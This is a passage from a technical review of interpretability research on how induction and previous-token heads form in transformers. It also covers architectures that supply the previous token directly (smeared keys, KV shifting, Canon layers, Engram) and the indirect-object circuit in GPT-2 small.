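and changes b and c in the same way. If all three start at 0.01, each grows very slowly because the other two are small. The table gives the time that the numbers still being learned take to reach one half.

| Still to learn | Fixed at 1 | Time to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | none | 98 |
| a and b | c | 4.1 |
| a | b and c | 0.7 |

In the first case, the three numbers stay below 0.1 for 90 of the 98 units of time, then rise quickly. They rise together, so a sudden drop in the loss doesn't imply that one part was learned before another.

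### Redundant heads in a small model

Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer model on a task that requires induction. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again, as in "A 0 B 1 A". The model had to give the label of the repeated image, which in this example is 0. There were 50 images and five labels, and the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model couldn't memorise which label belonged to which image. The model had eight heads in each layer, rotary encoding and no feed-forward layers.

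Accuracy first settled at about 50 percent, because the model had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence. It then jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. The model also did well on images and label pairs it had not seen in training.

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing any one except Head 3, the strongest, made almost no difference. Head 3 reached about 98 percent accuracy on its own, but so did the other seven heads together.

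The extra heads seem to speed up learning. The model still learned the task when any one second-layer head was the only one available throughout training, but it took longer. Head 3, the first to form in the full model, was also the fastest alone. The rest of the order differed, since Head 1 formed second in the full model but was the third slowest alone.

Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads in the first layer from their attention patterns. Removing them one at a time suggested that only one mattered. When the researchers instead left a single head active in each layer, each of the three was enough to raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. They conclude that the wiring is many-to-many, with several previous-token heads feeding several induction heads. There may therefore be no single previous-token head whose formation one could date.

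A further ablation removed a group of first-layer heads to test what they contribute, but kept either the second layer's attention weights or its values as they were in the intact model.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention weights kept | Accuracy with values kept |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mainly affect where the induction heads attend, as K-composition would predict. Elhage and colleagues inferred this link from their models' weights. This experiment tests it by intervention, but doesn't separate the keys from the queries. The other five heads mainly affect what the induction heads copy, so V-composition is important in this model, unlike in the models Elhage and colleagues studied. These five heads probably carry some matching information too, because accuracy stayed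 well above 50 percent without the previous-token heads.

These previous-token heads are more limited than those in a language model. They copy each image to the label after it but don't reliably copy a label to the image after it, because the task doesn't require it.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

To find out which parts slow the others down, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they set some of the model's activations to ideal values from the start of training and let the rest learn. Unlike ablating a finished model, clamping shows how the absence of one part affects how another learns. In these experiments they used only Head 3 in the second layer.

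| Supplied from the start | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A sudden change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one head | A similar change |
| The whole previous-token step, including the copied mark | A sharper change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label to the output | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
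| The previous-token step and copying to the output | A nearly smooth improvement |
| The induction head's attention weights | A smooth improvement |

From these results they identify three interacting parts: the previous-token step, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. They propose that the sudden change comes mainly from how these parts interact, as it does with a, b and c in the toy model. Earlier explanations focused on the first two parts and treated copying as easy.

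Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern barely affected when the induction head formed. This is evidence against the idea that the induction head is delayed mainly by the lack of a previous-token head. But the sequences were very short. At the first label there are only two tokens to attend to, so a head that spreads its weight evenly already gives the preceding image half of it, and at the second label a quarter. A ready-made previous-token head could help much more in a text of 1,000 tokens.

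Supplying the copied mark as well made a clear difference, but part of that may come from the researchers' clamp, which gave the second layer the marks and the original tokens separately instead of adding them together in the residual stream. They acknowledge that this makes the task somewhat easier. They also found that forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably because some of those heads help with copying.

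Another experiment shows why a finished previous-token head isn't immediately useful. Singh and colleagues froze the first layer of a fully trained model and trained a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when both layers started from the same random initialization than when they started from different ones. The first layer can write information about the previous token in many different directions, and the second layer has to learn to read the ones it uses.

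The data also affects how quickly the model learns the parts that determine when the sudden change happens. Adding images slowed the learning of matching but not copying, adding labels slowed copying but not matching, and either change delayed the full circuit. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason as extra labels, but they did not test this. They also do not report how adding images or labels affects the learning of the previous-token step.

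### Copying first, the previous token last

Bietti and colleagues studied the order more directly. Their two-layer model has three trained lookup tables: M₁ for the previous token, M₂ for the match and O for the output. They froze some of the tables for the first 300 training steps and measured how many of the intended links the others had learned.

M₁ and M₂ learned nothing until O had been learned, but O could learn the correct links while both attention layers still had random weights. Untrained attention is nearly uniform, so the second layer outputs roughly the average of everything in the context. This average is a poor basis for prediction, but it always contains the correct token if the trigger has appeared earlier, while other tokens are no more common than usual. Gradient descent can therefore train O to assign higher probability to tokens that are present in the context.

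Learning M₂ with M₁ frozen was easier than learning M₁ with M₂ frozen. Bietti and colleagues take this to mean that the model learns the second layer before the first. The two stages probably overlap, since training both matrices together seemed to help.

The model also learned the previous-token matrix M₁ unevenly. In sequences of 256 characters, it learned the links for the first 64 positions much sooner than those for later positions. Bietti and colleagues think this is because the head only has to mark the first occurrence of each trigger, which is usually early in the sequence. Learning one link doesn't help the model learn the next, because it stores each one separately.

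The match can begin to be learned before the previous-token head exists, because the causal mask supplies weak marks, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Suppose items and labels alternate, and an untrained first-layer head attends evenly to the current position and all earlier ones. The label at position 10 then gives its own item, at position 9, a weight of 1/10. The next label gives that item a weight of 1/12, and each later label gives it less. Earlier labels can't attend to it at all. The item's own label therefore carries slightly more of it than any other label does, and the second layer can start to learn from that difference.

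Muşat and colleagues built a minimal model to analyse this process. It reads N item–label pairs followed by one of the items, and predicts that item's label. It has two layers with one head each, and keeps each layer's output separate from the earlier contents of the residual stream instead of adding the two together. If its vectors for items, labels and positions each have D entries, the model has 28D² weights. The researchers prove that, if all the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change the weights along only 19 directions, regardless of D and N.

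In the experiments, only three of the 19 parameters became large. α makes each label attend to the item before it, β makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching mark, and γ copies the attended label to the output. When only these three could change, training looked much the same and was slightly faster, so the other 16 don't seem to help the circuit form.

They then prove that the parameters reach one half in the order γ (copying), β (matching), α (the previous-token link). As the number of pairs N grows, the time for γ increases roughly in proportion to N, and the times for β and α increase roughly in proportion to N². Matching is slow because the untrained first layer gives only weak marks. Once the model has learned copying and matching, the first layer gets a strong gradient to attend correctly, so it learns the previous-token link soon after.

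The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and low for a previous-token head. In the proof, α is the attention score that a label gives its own item, and all other scores are 0. At α = ½, the item gets only e^½ (about 1.65) times the weight of any other token. With 20 tokens available, this is 8 percent of the attention, compared with 5 percent for an untrained head. The theorem is therefore more about when each part begins to stand out than about when a sharp previous-token head exists.

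The proof of the order also assumes that only α, β and γ can change, that all vectors are exactly orthogonal and that the question is always about the last pair. Simulations of the minimal model agreed with the predicted times. Muşat and colleagues also trained a more ordinary two-layer transformer and found the same three parts in its final weights, but those weights can't show the order in which the parts formed.

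### Proofs that choose the order in advance

Some theoretical results can't show which head is learned first because they depend on training the parts in stages. Bietti and colleagues chose to train O, then M₂, then M₁, and prove that one gradient step on each is enough to produce the induction circuit in a simplified setting.

Wang, E and colleagues (2024) chose the opposite order in *How Transformers Get Rich*. They trained the first layer alone until it attended only to the previous token, then froze it and trained the second layer. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) also trained in stages in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. According to Muşat and colleagues, they showed that a two-layer transformer trained this way can learn to continue sequences in which each token depends on an earlier one, with probabilities it must infer from the context. Such proofs show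 that gradient descent can find the circuit, but not which head would form first if both could learn from the beginning.

In the second stage of the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the model has to learn both induction and a simpler rule, copying the token two places before the current one. It learns most of the simpler rule quickly while making less than 1 percent progress on induction. Progress on induction then plateaus before suddenly improving, even though the model has had a perfect previous-token head all along.

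The plateau arises because the second layer's query and key weights multiply each other, so each grows slowly while the other is small. The plateau's length is proportional to log(1/σ), where σ is the size of the starting weights, so reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the length. This agrees with the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, where a sudden change remained after they supplied the whole previous-token step.

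The evidence that copying is learned early is fairly consistent. Copying is learned first in the models of both Bietti and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues. Singh and colleagues tested checkpoints saved during ordinary training, and the copying part of their model worked before the rest did.

The evidence that the previous-token head is learned last is narrower, because it comes from tasks that give the model no reason to learn one except induction. In ordinary text, the previous token also helps predict short phrases. After "well", for example, "as" is much more likely if the word before "well" was also "as". A language model could therefore learn a previous-token head before it has any use for induction. Wang and colleagues make a related point about their simple rule, which uses the token two places back because a model whose first layer has already retrieved the previous token could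 trivially output that token.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues studied the timing in models trained on natural text. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, and also studied six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured the heads' induction scores at each checkpoint and took induction heads to emerge when the highest score began to rise rapidly.

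The number of updates before that point depended on the batch size B, which is the number of texts per update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens per text:

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying by B × C gives the number of tokens:

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the equation gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With the Pythia models' 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. With a larger batch, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. This may explain why estimates of the number of tokens needed for induction heads to form vary so widely. An earlier study by Aoyama and Wilcox put the number between 64 million and 2 billion.

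Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the fit because both counts automatically rise with the batch and context sizes. In a stricter test, the equation was fitted to 80 percent of the models and used to predict the number of updates for the rest. It explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance. Model size made no significant difference. The six Pythia models are a good test of this claim about size, but because they all have the same batch and context sizes, they add only one combination to the test of the equation.

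In this equation, a longer context makes induction heads form earlier, whereas in the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues it delays them. The extra pairs in the minimal model only add distractors, since there is still just one label to predict. In ordinary pretraining, a longer text also adds more predictions to each update and more repeated pairs of tokens to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right token.

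### How much repetition the data need

Repeated pairs were necessary for induction heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. When they kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the share of texts with repeated pairs, more repetition made induction heads stronger but didn't significantly change when they emerged.

They then trained 60 small models on artificial text based on natural word-pair statistics, and controlled two properties of the repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that complete the pattern "A B ... A", and reliability is the probability that B comes next. Induction heads formed only if both were high enough. The fitted boundary between success and failure was

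reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

B has to follow about 37 percent of the time if 10 percent of tokens complete the pattern, and about 89 percent of the time if 1 percent do.

Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. A frequency of 10 percent with a reliability of 90 percent produces as many complete repeats as the reverse, but induction heads formed only in the first case. This makes sense because a head that copies B is usually wrong when reliability is 10 percent, no matter how high the frequency is.

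The wider structure of the text also mattered. In fully artificial text, where only the imposed repetition made the current token informative about the next one, no head reached a high score even when frequency and reliability were both 90 percent. Other measures showed some induction-like behaviour in these models. When repetition was close to the boundary, induction heads formed only if the text also had groups of tokens that behaved alike and, as in natural language, a few very common tokens and many rare ones.

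### What the pretraining studies leave open

Aoyama and colleagues don't track previous-token heads separately. They measure the induction score, the head's direct contribution to predicting the right token, and how often the model predicts that token. All three concern the induction head or the model's behaviour, so a previous-token head could form long before the scores rise without affecting them.

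The same is true of Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), who studied Pythia models in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They slightly varied the weights around saved points in training and measured whether the losses on different tokens rose and fell together. Among tokens that continue a repeated pattern, this relationship began to change after about 128 updates, strengthened until about 30,000 and then weakened. The change began earlier than the 390 updates that the equation gives for Pythia, but the method measures how the model learns from these tokens, not whether a particular head has formed.

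Lee and colleagues also gave repeated patterns more weight in the loss while training a small language model. This sped up the formation of induction heads considerably more when the circuit was beginning to form than earlier in training. The model may need something else in place before it can benefit from the extra weight. That could be a previous-token head or the ability to copy, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

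One could compute the previous-token score for every head at each Pythia checkpoint and compare it with the induction scores. If the previous-token scores rose first, that would count against the order in the simplified models, but it wouldn't prove that the induction heads depend on those previous-token heads. Testing that would require removing the early previous-token heads, continuing training, and seeing whether induction is delayed or other heads take their place.

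## Architectures that supply the previous token directly

A designer can give a transformer direct access to the preceding token, so that the model doesn't have to learn a previous-token head. If such heads exist mainly to prepare keys for induction heads, a model with this built-in access should be able to learn induction with fewer layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, using an architecture they call smeared keys.

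### Mixing each key with the one before it

With smeared keys, a head replaces its usual key at position j with a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key, and the queries and values stay as they were.

Suppose the text is "BOS A B C A" and the model has to predict what follows the last A. If a full match between query and key scores 10 and anything else scores 0, the scores from the last A are:

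| Token | Ordinary keys (s = 1) | Even mixture (s = 0.5) | Mostly the previous key (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight on B | below 0.01% | 33% | 99.9% |

With ordinary keys, the head attends to the other A but not to B, the token after it. With s = 0.1, it attends almost entirely to B, and it copies B's own value because the values aren't smeared. The key at B already contains the information about A that a previous-token head supplies in the two-layer circuit, so one layer is enough.

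Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, each with an ordinary control model of the same size, trained the same way. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rises abruptly during training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, but it never becomes large in an ordinary one-layer model. The one-layer model with smeared keys also showed the abrupt rise, and the two-layer model with smeared keys showed it earlier than its control.

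This is stronger evidence than timing alone, since two things can appear together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues had worried that the sudden change might happen when a model learns to combine layers in general, which would make induction and many other abilities possible. But a model with a single attention layer has no other attention layer to combine it with, and it still improved once its keys contained the previous token.

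The experiment also tests K-composition, because smearing changes the keys themselves. The same study's main ablations did not test it because they held later attention patterns fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had done.

Smearing may also help in ways other than induction. With an even mixture, the key at "York" in "New York" contains both words, so a head can respond to that pair. An ordinary first-layer head can't, and this ability could account for some of the improvement. The researchers also don't discuss whether the two-layer smeared model still learned previous-token heads in its first layer.

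The result is even weaker evidence about large models, because the smeared models had at most two layers, while the largest ordinary model in the study had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. They warn that bigger models may also use other mechanisms or change mechanisms during training.

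### Shifting both keys and values

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea to values and tried it in models of up to 19 billion parameters. Their design computes

k′ⱼ = α₁kⱼ + α₂kⱼ₋₁

v′ⱼ = β₁vⱼ + β₂vⱼ₋₁

The four weights are trainable and can be negative. A head does induction if it uses the previous token's key (α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1) and the current token's value (β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0). With the opposite choice, it finds an earlier A and copies the token before it.

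Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer can reproduce an idealised induction head exactly. The two-layer construction they compare it with needs vectors twice as wide and only approximates the head. They note that this comparison doesn't prove ordinary attention needs the extra width, because a better two-layer construction might exist.

Their toy experiment is good evidence that shifting removes the need for a separate previous-token step. They generated random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. An ordinary one-layer model struggled, while a one-layer model with shifting and almost the same number of parameters learned the task perfectly. It also learned much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters, so added capacity can't be the reason. When they reduced the vector width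 to 8, the two-layer model did very poorly.

They also tested about 200 fixed three-token phrases, where the model had to predict the third token from the first two. Shifting made no difference in models from about 800 parameters to 50 million, so the induction result is less likely to come from a general advantage in learning. An ordinary single layer can already learn fixed phrases, because the last token can attend to the one before it without a changed key.

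The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues trained pairs of 2.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and pairs of 19-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. The table gives scores in percent. MMLU tests knowledge across many school and university subjects.

| Model and test | Ordinary | With shifting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9B, average of eight benchmarks | 36.45 | 38.57 |
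| 2.9B, MMLU with five worked examples | 37.26 | 40.88 |
| 2.9B, MMLU without the multiple-choice format | 30.41 | 32.17 |
| 19B, average of eight benchmarks | 38.06 | 38.83 |

The MMLU score rose more when the prompt contained examples and answer options, and better induction might help the model use these. But the score also rose by 1.76 points when the test measured stored knowledge more directly, where induction should matter less. The results also come from single training runs on private data.

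Part of the gain plausibly comes from easier optimisation. At 1.5 billion parameters, shifting lowered the training loss with all five random seeds, so the benefit seems reliable. But at a very high learning rate, the ordinary model diverged with all five seeds and the shifted model with none. Xu and colleagues suggest that mixing neighbouring keys and values makes optimisation smoother. They think this partly explains why the lead was larger at 2.9 billion parameters than at 19 billion, since they trained the smaller pair with four times the learning rate.

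### What the shifted heads learned

The learned weights show only part of how the 2.9-billion-parameter model works. The model has 128 sets of keys and values, each shared by several heads. The table shows how many sets give more weight to the current token and how many to the previous one.

| | Key mostly from current token | Key mostly from previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Value mostly from current token | 50 | 17 |
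| Value mostly from previous token | 9 | 52 |

Only 17 of the 128 sets have the arrangement that induction needs. Xu and colleagues drew the starting weights at random and independently for keys and values, so about 32 sets should have begun in each cell. Training therefore made the induction arrangement less common. This is surprising if induction is the main reason for the gains, although shifting could still help induction, since a model may need only a few such heads.

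The 52 sets in the bottom right are more interesting for studying previous-token heads. If a head takes both its keys and its values entirely from the previous token, the latest token it can read is the one before the current token. This has the same effect as Wang and Sato's strict mask, so the head only has to prefer the latest available position. The trained heads use mixtures, so they only approximate this. Still, shifting may sometimes make previous-token heads easier to build rather than unnecessary.

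### Mixing the last four tokens

Shifting still works inside an attention head. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead adds small layers that mix neighbouring vectors anywhere in the network. These Canon layers take their name from the musical form in which voices repeat a melody after a delay. For a vector hₜ at position t, a Canon layer computes

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

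The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of a vector has its own weight. The full design applies this before attention; to the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward network; and inside that network.

Separate weights for each entry help a later head distinguish A as the previous token from A as the current token, as the marks do in the two-layer circuit. Allen-Zhu reports that giving every entry the same weight, such as 0.4 for the previous vector, can worsen performance.

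In a copying test with 500-token sequences, an ordinary one-layer model with rotary encoding needed vectors with at least 128 entries. With either a second layer or Canon layers, 16 entries were enough. These results agree with the smeared-key and shifting experiments, and with the capacity limit on ordinary one-layer models.

Allen-Zhu's main results concern harder tasks. In one, the model reads a shuffled list of links between items and must name the item several links away without writing out the steps. After training on questions with up to eight links, the ordinary model had almost zero accuracy on four-link questions, while the model with Canon layers exceeded 50 percent on eight-link questions. In a version where each link took 10 to 14 tokens, the ordinary model failed completely and the Canon model reached high accuracy on 16-link questions.

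That second version shows that the benefit goes beyond passing along one token, since a link is much longer than the four-token window. Allen-Zhu argues that local mixing builds better representations of short segments, which attention can then connect. Previous-token heads could contribute to these representations in an ordinary model, but the experiment doesn't identify any heads that Canon layers replaced.

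Extra parameters probably don't explain the improvement. Canon layers increased the small models' parameter counts by about 0.5 percent, and even layers with fixed random weights improved results notably. Every model was trained for the same number of steps, so Allen-Zhu treats the results as differences in how quickly models learn, not in what they could eventually learn. An unoptimised implementation of Canon layers slowed a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 12 to 21 percent, depending on the operation.

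The location of the gains counts more strongly against the view that Canon layers mainly replace early previous-token heads. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports that Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small fraction of the gain on the multi-step task. Most of the gain came from later layers. Ordinary models can also have previous-token heads in later layers, as GPT-2 small does in its fifth, but a more efficient first step can't account for most of the improvement.

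### What local mixing does for NoPE

The results for models without position encoding (NoPE) are more direct evidence about local order. A first-layer NoPE head can't reliably find the previous token in arbitrary text, but a Canon layer supplies it directly. Adding Canon layers brought NoPE models to about the level of rotary models on the artificial tasks. The same happened with 1.3-billion-parameter language models trained on 100 billion tokens, although changing the random seed alone shifted some benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points at that scale.

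This suggests that NoPE models had been at a disadvantage largely because they couldn't easily recover short-range order. A Canon layer supplies three earlier tokens and their order, so the result doesn't show that the previous token alone was responsible.

With Canon layers, models also did better with rotary encoding on a quarter of the dimensions than on all or none. In Barbero and colleagues' experiment without Canon layers, rotating only a quarter made perplexity slightly worse. The two studies used different models and tests, but their results are consistent with Canon layers taking over some of the short-range work.

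Allen-Zhu found similar effects outside standard transformers. Mamba2, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of full attention, has a built-in layer that mixes nearby tokens. Removing this layer lowered Mamba2's performance to that of a simpler model, gated linear attention. Direct access to neighbouring tokens is therefore useful even in a model without ordinary attention heads.

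### Looking up stored phrases

DeepSeek's Engram gives the model a vector for the last few tokens as a unit. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, and ignores differences such as capitalisation. A hash function, which turns each phrase into a row number, selects learned vectors from large tables. Joining these vectors gives a memory vector e, and the layer computes

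gate = sigmoid(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

output = gate × W_V e

where h is the current residual-stream vector, d is its length, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The sigmoid keeps the gate between 0 and 1. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, the gate can reduce its contribution to almost nothing. A further small layer mixes the outputs across positions before they enter the residual stream.

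Engram does only part of what a previous-token head does. A head can use the same matrices to copy any token to the next position, even if it has never seen the pair. Engram has to learn what to store in its rows. After Engram merges token variants, about 99,000 distinct tokens remain, which gives almost 10 billion possible pairs, so many pairs have to share rows. Engram can store useful information about "New York", but it isn't a good way to mark any token with the one before it, as induction requires.

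To control for model size, Cheng and colleagues started from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward networks, or experts. They removed some experts and used the freed parameters for Engram. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

| Measure | Without Engram | With Engram |
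|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (lower is better) | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The gains therefore don't come from having more parameters. But a table may store common phrases more efficiently than experts do, which could explain the gains whether or not the previous-token heads change.

Cheng and colleagues argue that lookups also free attention for more distant information. To test this, they trained both models further on long texts, starting from checkpoints with the same loss. Accuracy at finding several requested items in a long text was 97.0 percent with Engram and 84.2 percent without it. On a variable-tracking task, it was 87.2 percent with Engram and 77.0 percent without it. Accuracy at finding a single item was slightly lower with Engram, at 97.6 percent compared with 100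 percent. The improvements fit the explanation, but measuring the heads' attention to nearby tokens would test it more directly.

Cheng and colleagues have evidence that Engram changes the early layers. With Engram, intermediate predictions approach the final prediction in earlier layers, and the vectors in the fifth layer most resemble those in about the twelfth layer of the model without Engram. They conclude that Engram saves the early layers from assembling familiar phrases. But a row in Engram's table can also store which tokens usually follow a phrase, which would improve early predictions even if the model kept all its previous-token heads.

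The best location for the lookup also suggests that local processing happens early. In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best in the second layer, with a loss of 1.770. It did worse in the first layer and became less useful deeper in the network. Cheng and colleagues think that one round of attention gives the gate enough context to judge whether a stored phrase fits. The same model without Engram had a loss of 1.808, but it also had 1.6 billion fewer parameters.

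DeepSeek has since released a model that uses Engram. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two Engram modules with 196 billion parameters in total, and says the developers dropped the small mixing layer because its gains didn't justify the added complexity. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that Qwen's version keeps it. DeepSeek's choice is only weak evidence about Canon layers, because Engram's mixing layer combines stored phrases at intervals of three tokens rather than adjacent tokens.

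*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) also gives practical reasons for using phrase lookup. It adds capacity with very little computation per token, and the tables can stay in ordinary computer memory until the model needs them. Adoption by two developers is evidence that the method is useful, but not that it replaces previous-token heads.

### How to tell whether a model still needs the heads

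The one-layer experiments show most clearly that built-in access to the previous token can replace a previous-token head, because a one-layer model has no earlier layer to hold such a head. In deeper models, the better benchmark scores don't show whether the heads disappeared, moved to another layer or stayed the same.

One could test this with the two 2.9-billion-parameter models from Xu and colleagues, who have published the weights of both. The usual previous-token score would be misleading for the shifted model, because a head that attends to its own position can receive the previous token's value through β₂. The amount of the previous token's value in the output at position i is

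β₁ × weight(i, i − 1) + β₂ × weight(i, i)

An ordinary head has β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, so this reduces to the usual weight. If the shifted model had far fewer high-scoring heads, it would probably have less need to copy the previous token forward. If it had just as many, the shift would more likely be making it easier for those heads to do that copying. To test whether induction depends on the shifted keys, one could set α₂ to zero in selected heads of the trained model and then measure induction on random repeated tokens.

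## Other circuits that use the previous token: indirect objects and multi-token words

In ordinary induction, the information that a previous-token head copies from the preceding token helps the model repeat a sequence. GPT-2 small also uses this kind of information to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Previous-token heads may also help models combine the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, but the evidence that they carry the information in this case is much less complete.

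### Who gets the drink

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* traces how GPT-2 small finds this answer. The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before softmax. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 (e^3.56) times as probable as the wrong one.

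The previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 add information about "John" to the residual stream at "went", the token after the first "John". At the second "John", two induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, match the current token to that information and attend to "went".

Later heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John", whereas ordinary induction would predict "went" again. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) in layers 7 and 8 read this pointer from the second "John", which gets about half of their attention, and copy it to the final "to". Their output enters the queries of three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 and steers them away from "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to.

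### Evidence for each link

The researchers introduced path patching to find out which heads feed into which others. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They passed the replacement only to the chosen receiving heads, without routing it through any other head. If the logit difference fell, that connection had carried information the task needed.

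When they patched the keys of the induction heads at "went", L4H11 and L2H2 had the largest effects. Li's intervention and Yedidia's "turtle" and "pirate" test had left this link to the induction heads open. Patching the queries at the second "John" had no significant effect. This is evidence, at least in these sentences, against the alternative algorithm in which one head copies the position of an earlier match and another attends to the token after it. L4H11 and L2H2 also had the highest previous-token scores of all 144 heads on random tokens, so they attend to the previous token in other text too.

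The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, its position, or both. To separate these signals, the researchers replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

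Reversing the position alone makes the model favour "John", whereas reversing the name only halves its preference for "Mary". The position signal comes from earlier in the model, from the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads, which form a second route. Changing the position information in their output had at least 88 percent of the effect of changing the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 percent.

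It is less clear how the model represents this position. Adding words to the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, so it isn't an absolute position. The researchers expect it to be mainly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it as an instruction to avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence. Extra words at the start change neither the distance nor the order of the names, so that test can't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers also didn't investigate how an induction head that attends to "went" produces a pointer to "John". The head might copy position information from "went", which always comes immediately after the name.

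### The route that needs no previous-token head

Two other heads, L0H1 and L3H0, which the researchers call duplicate-token heads, attend directly from the second "John" to the first. A third head, L0H10, does the same less cleanly. These heads also supply the S-inhibition heads with a position signal, but they don't need a mark at "went" because they only have to recognise a repeated token. The researchers did not have time to check whether the heads' weights favour identical tokens, but Kamoda and colleagues later found this preference in the weights of L0H1.

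The researchers isolated the circuit by replacing every other head's output with an average, then removed parts of the circuit in the same way.

| Removed from the circuit | Logit difference | "Mary" to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 | 14 to 1 |
| L2H2 | 2.28 | 10 to 1 |
| L4H11 | 1.75 | 6 to 1 |
| Both previous-token heads | 1.31 | 4 to 1 |
| Four induction heads | 0.97 | 3 to 1 |
| Three duplicate-token heads | 0.60 | 2 to 1 |
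| Four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 | 1.3 to 1 |

(The odds are calculated from the average logit differences. The induction heads include two weaker ones, L5H8 and L5H9.)

Removing both previous-token heads halves the logit difference, but the model still favours "Mary". Removing the duplicate-token heads does more damage. Neither route fully compensates for the loss of the other. The previous-token heads account for much of this behaviour but not all of it, and the model could solve an easier version of the task without them.

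The whole circuit has 26 heads and recovers 87 percent of the model's logit difference, which would be about 3.10. The table gives 2.62, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the table's values are best compared with one another.

The circuit recovers most of the behaviour but may still be incomplete. When the researchers removed one class of heads at a time, the circuit and the full model responded similarly. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the two differ, they found some that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart. All four of the sets they list contain L2H2 or L4H11, along with heads of other kinds, so the account of what happens when these heads are removed may be missing something. GPT-2 small can also compensate for removed heads. When the researchers removed all three name movers from the full model, other heads took over and the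 logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

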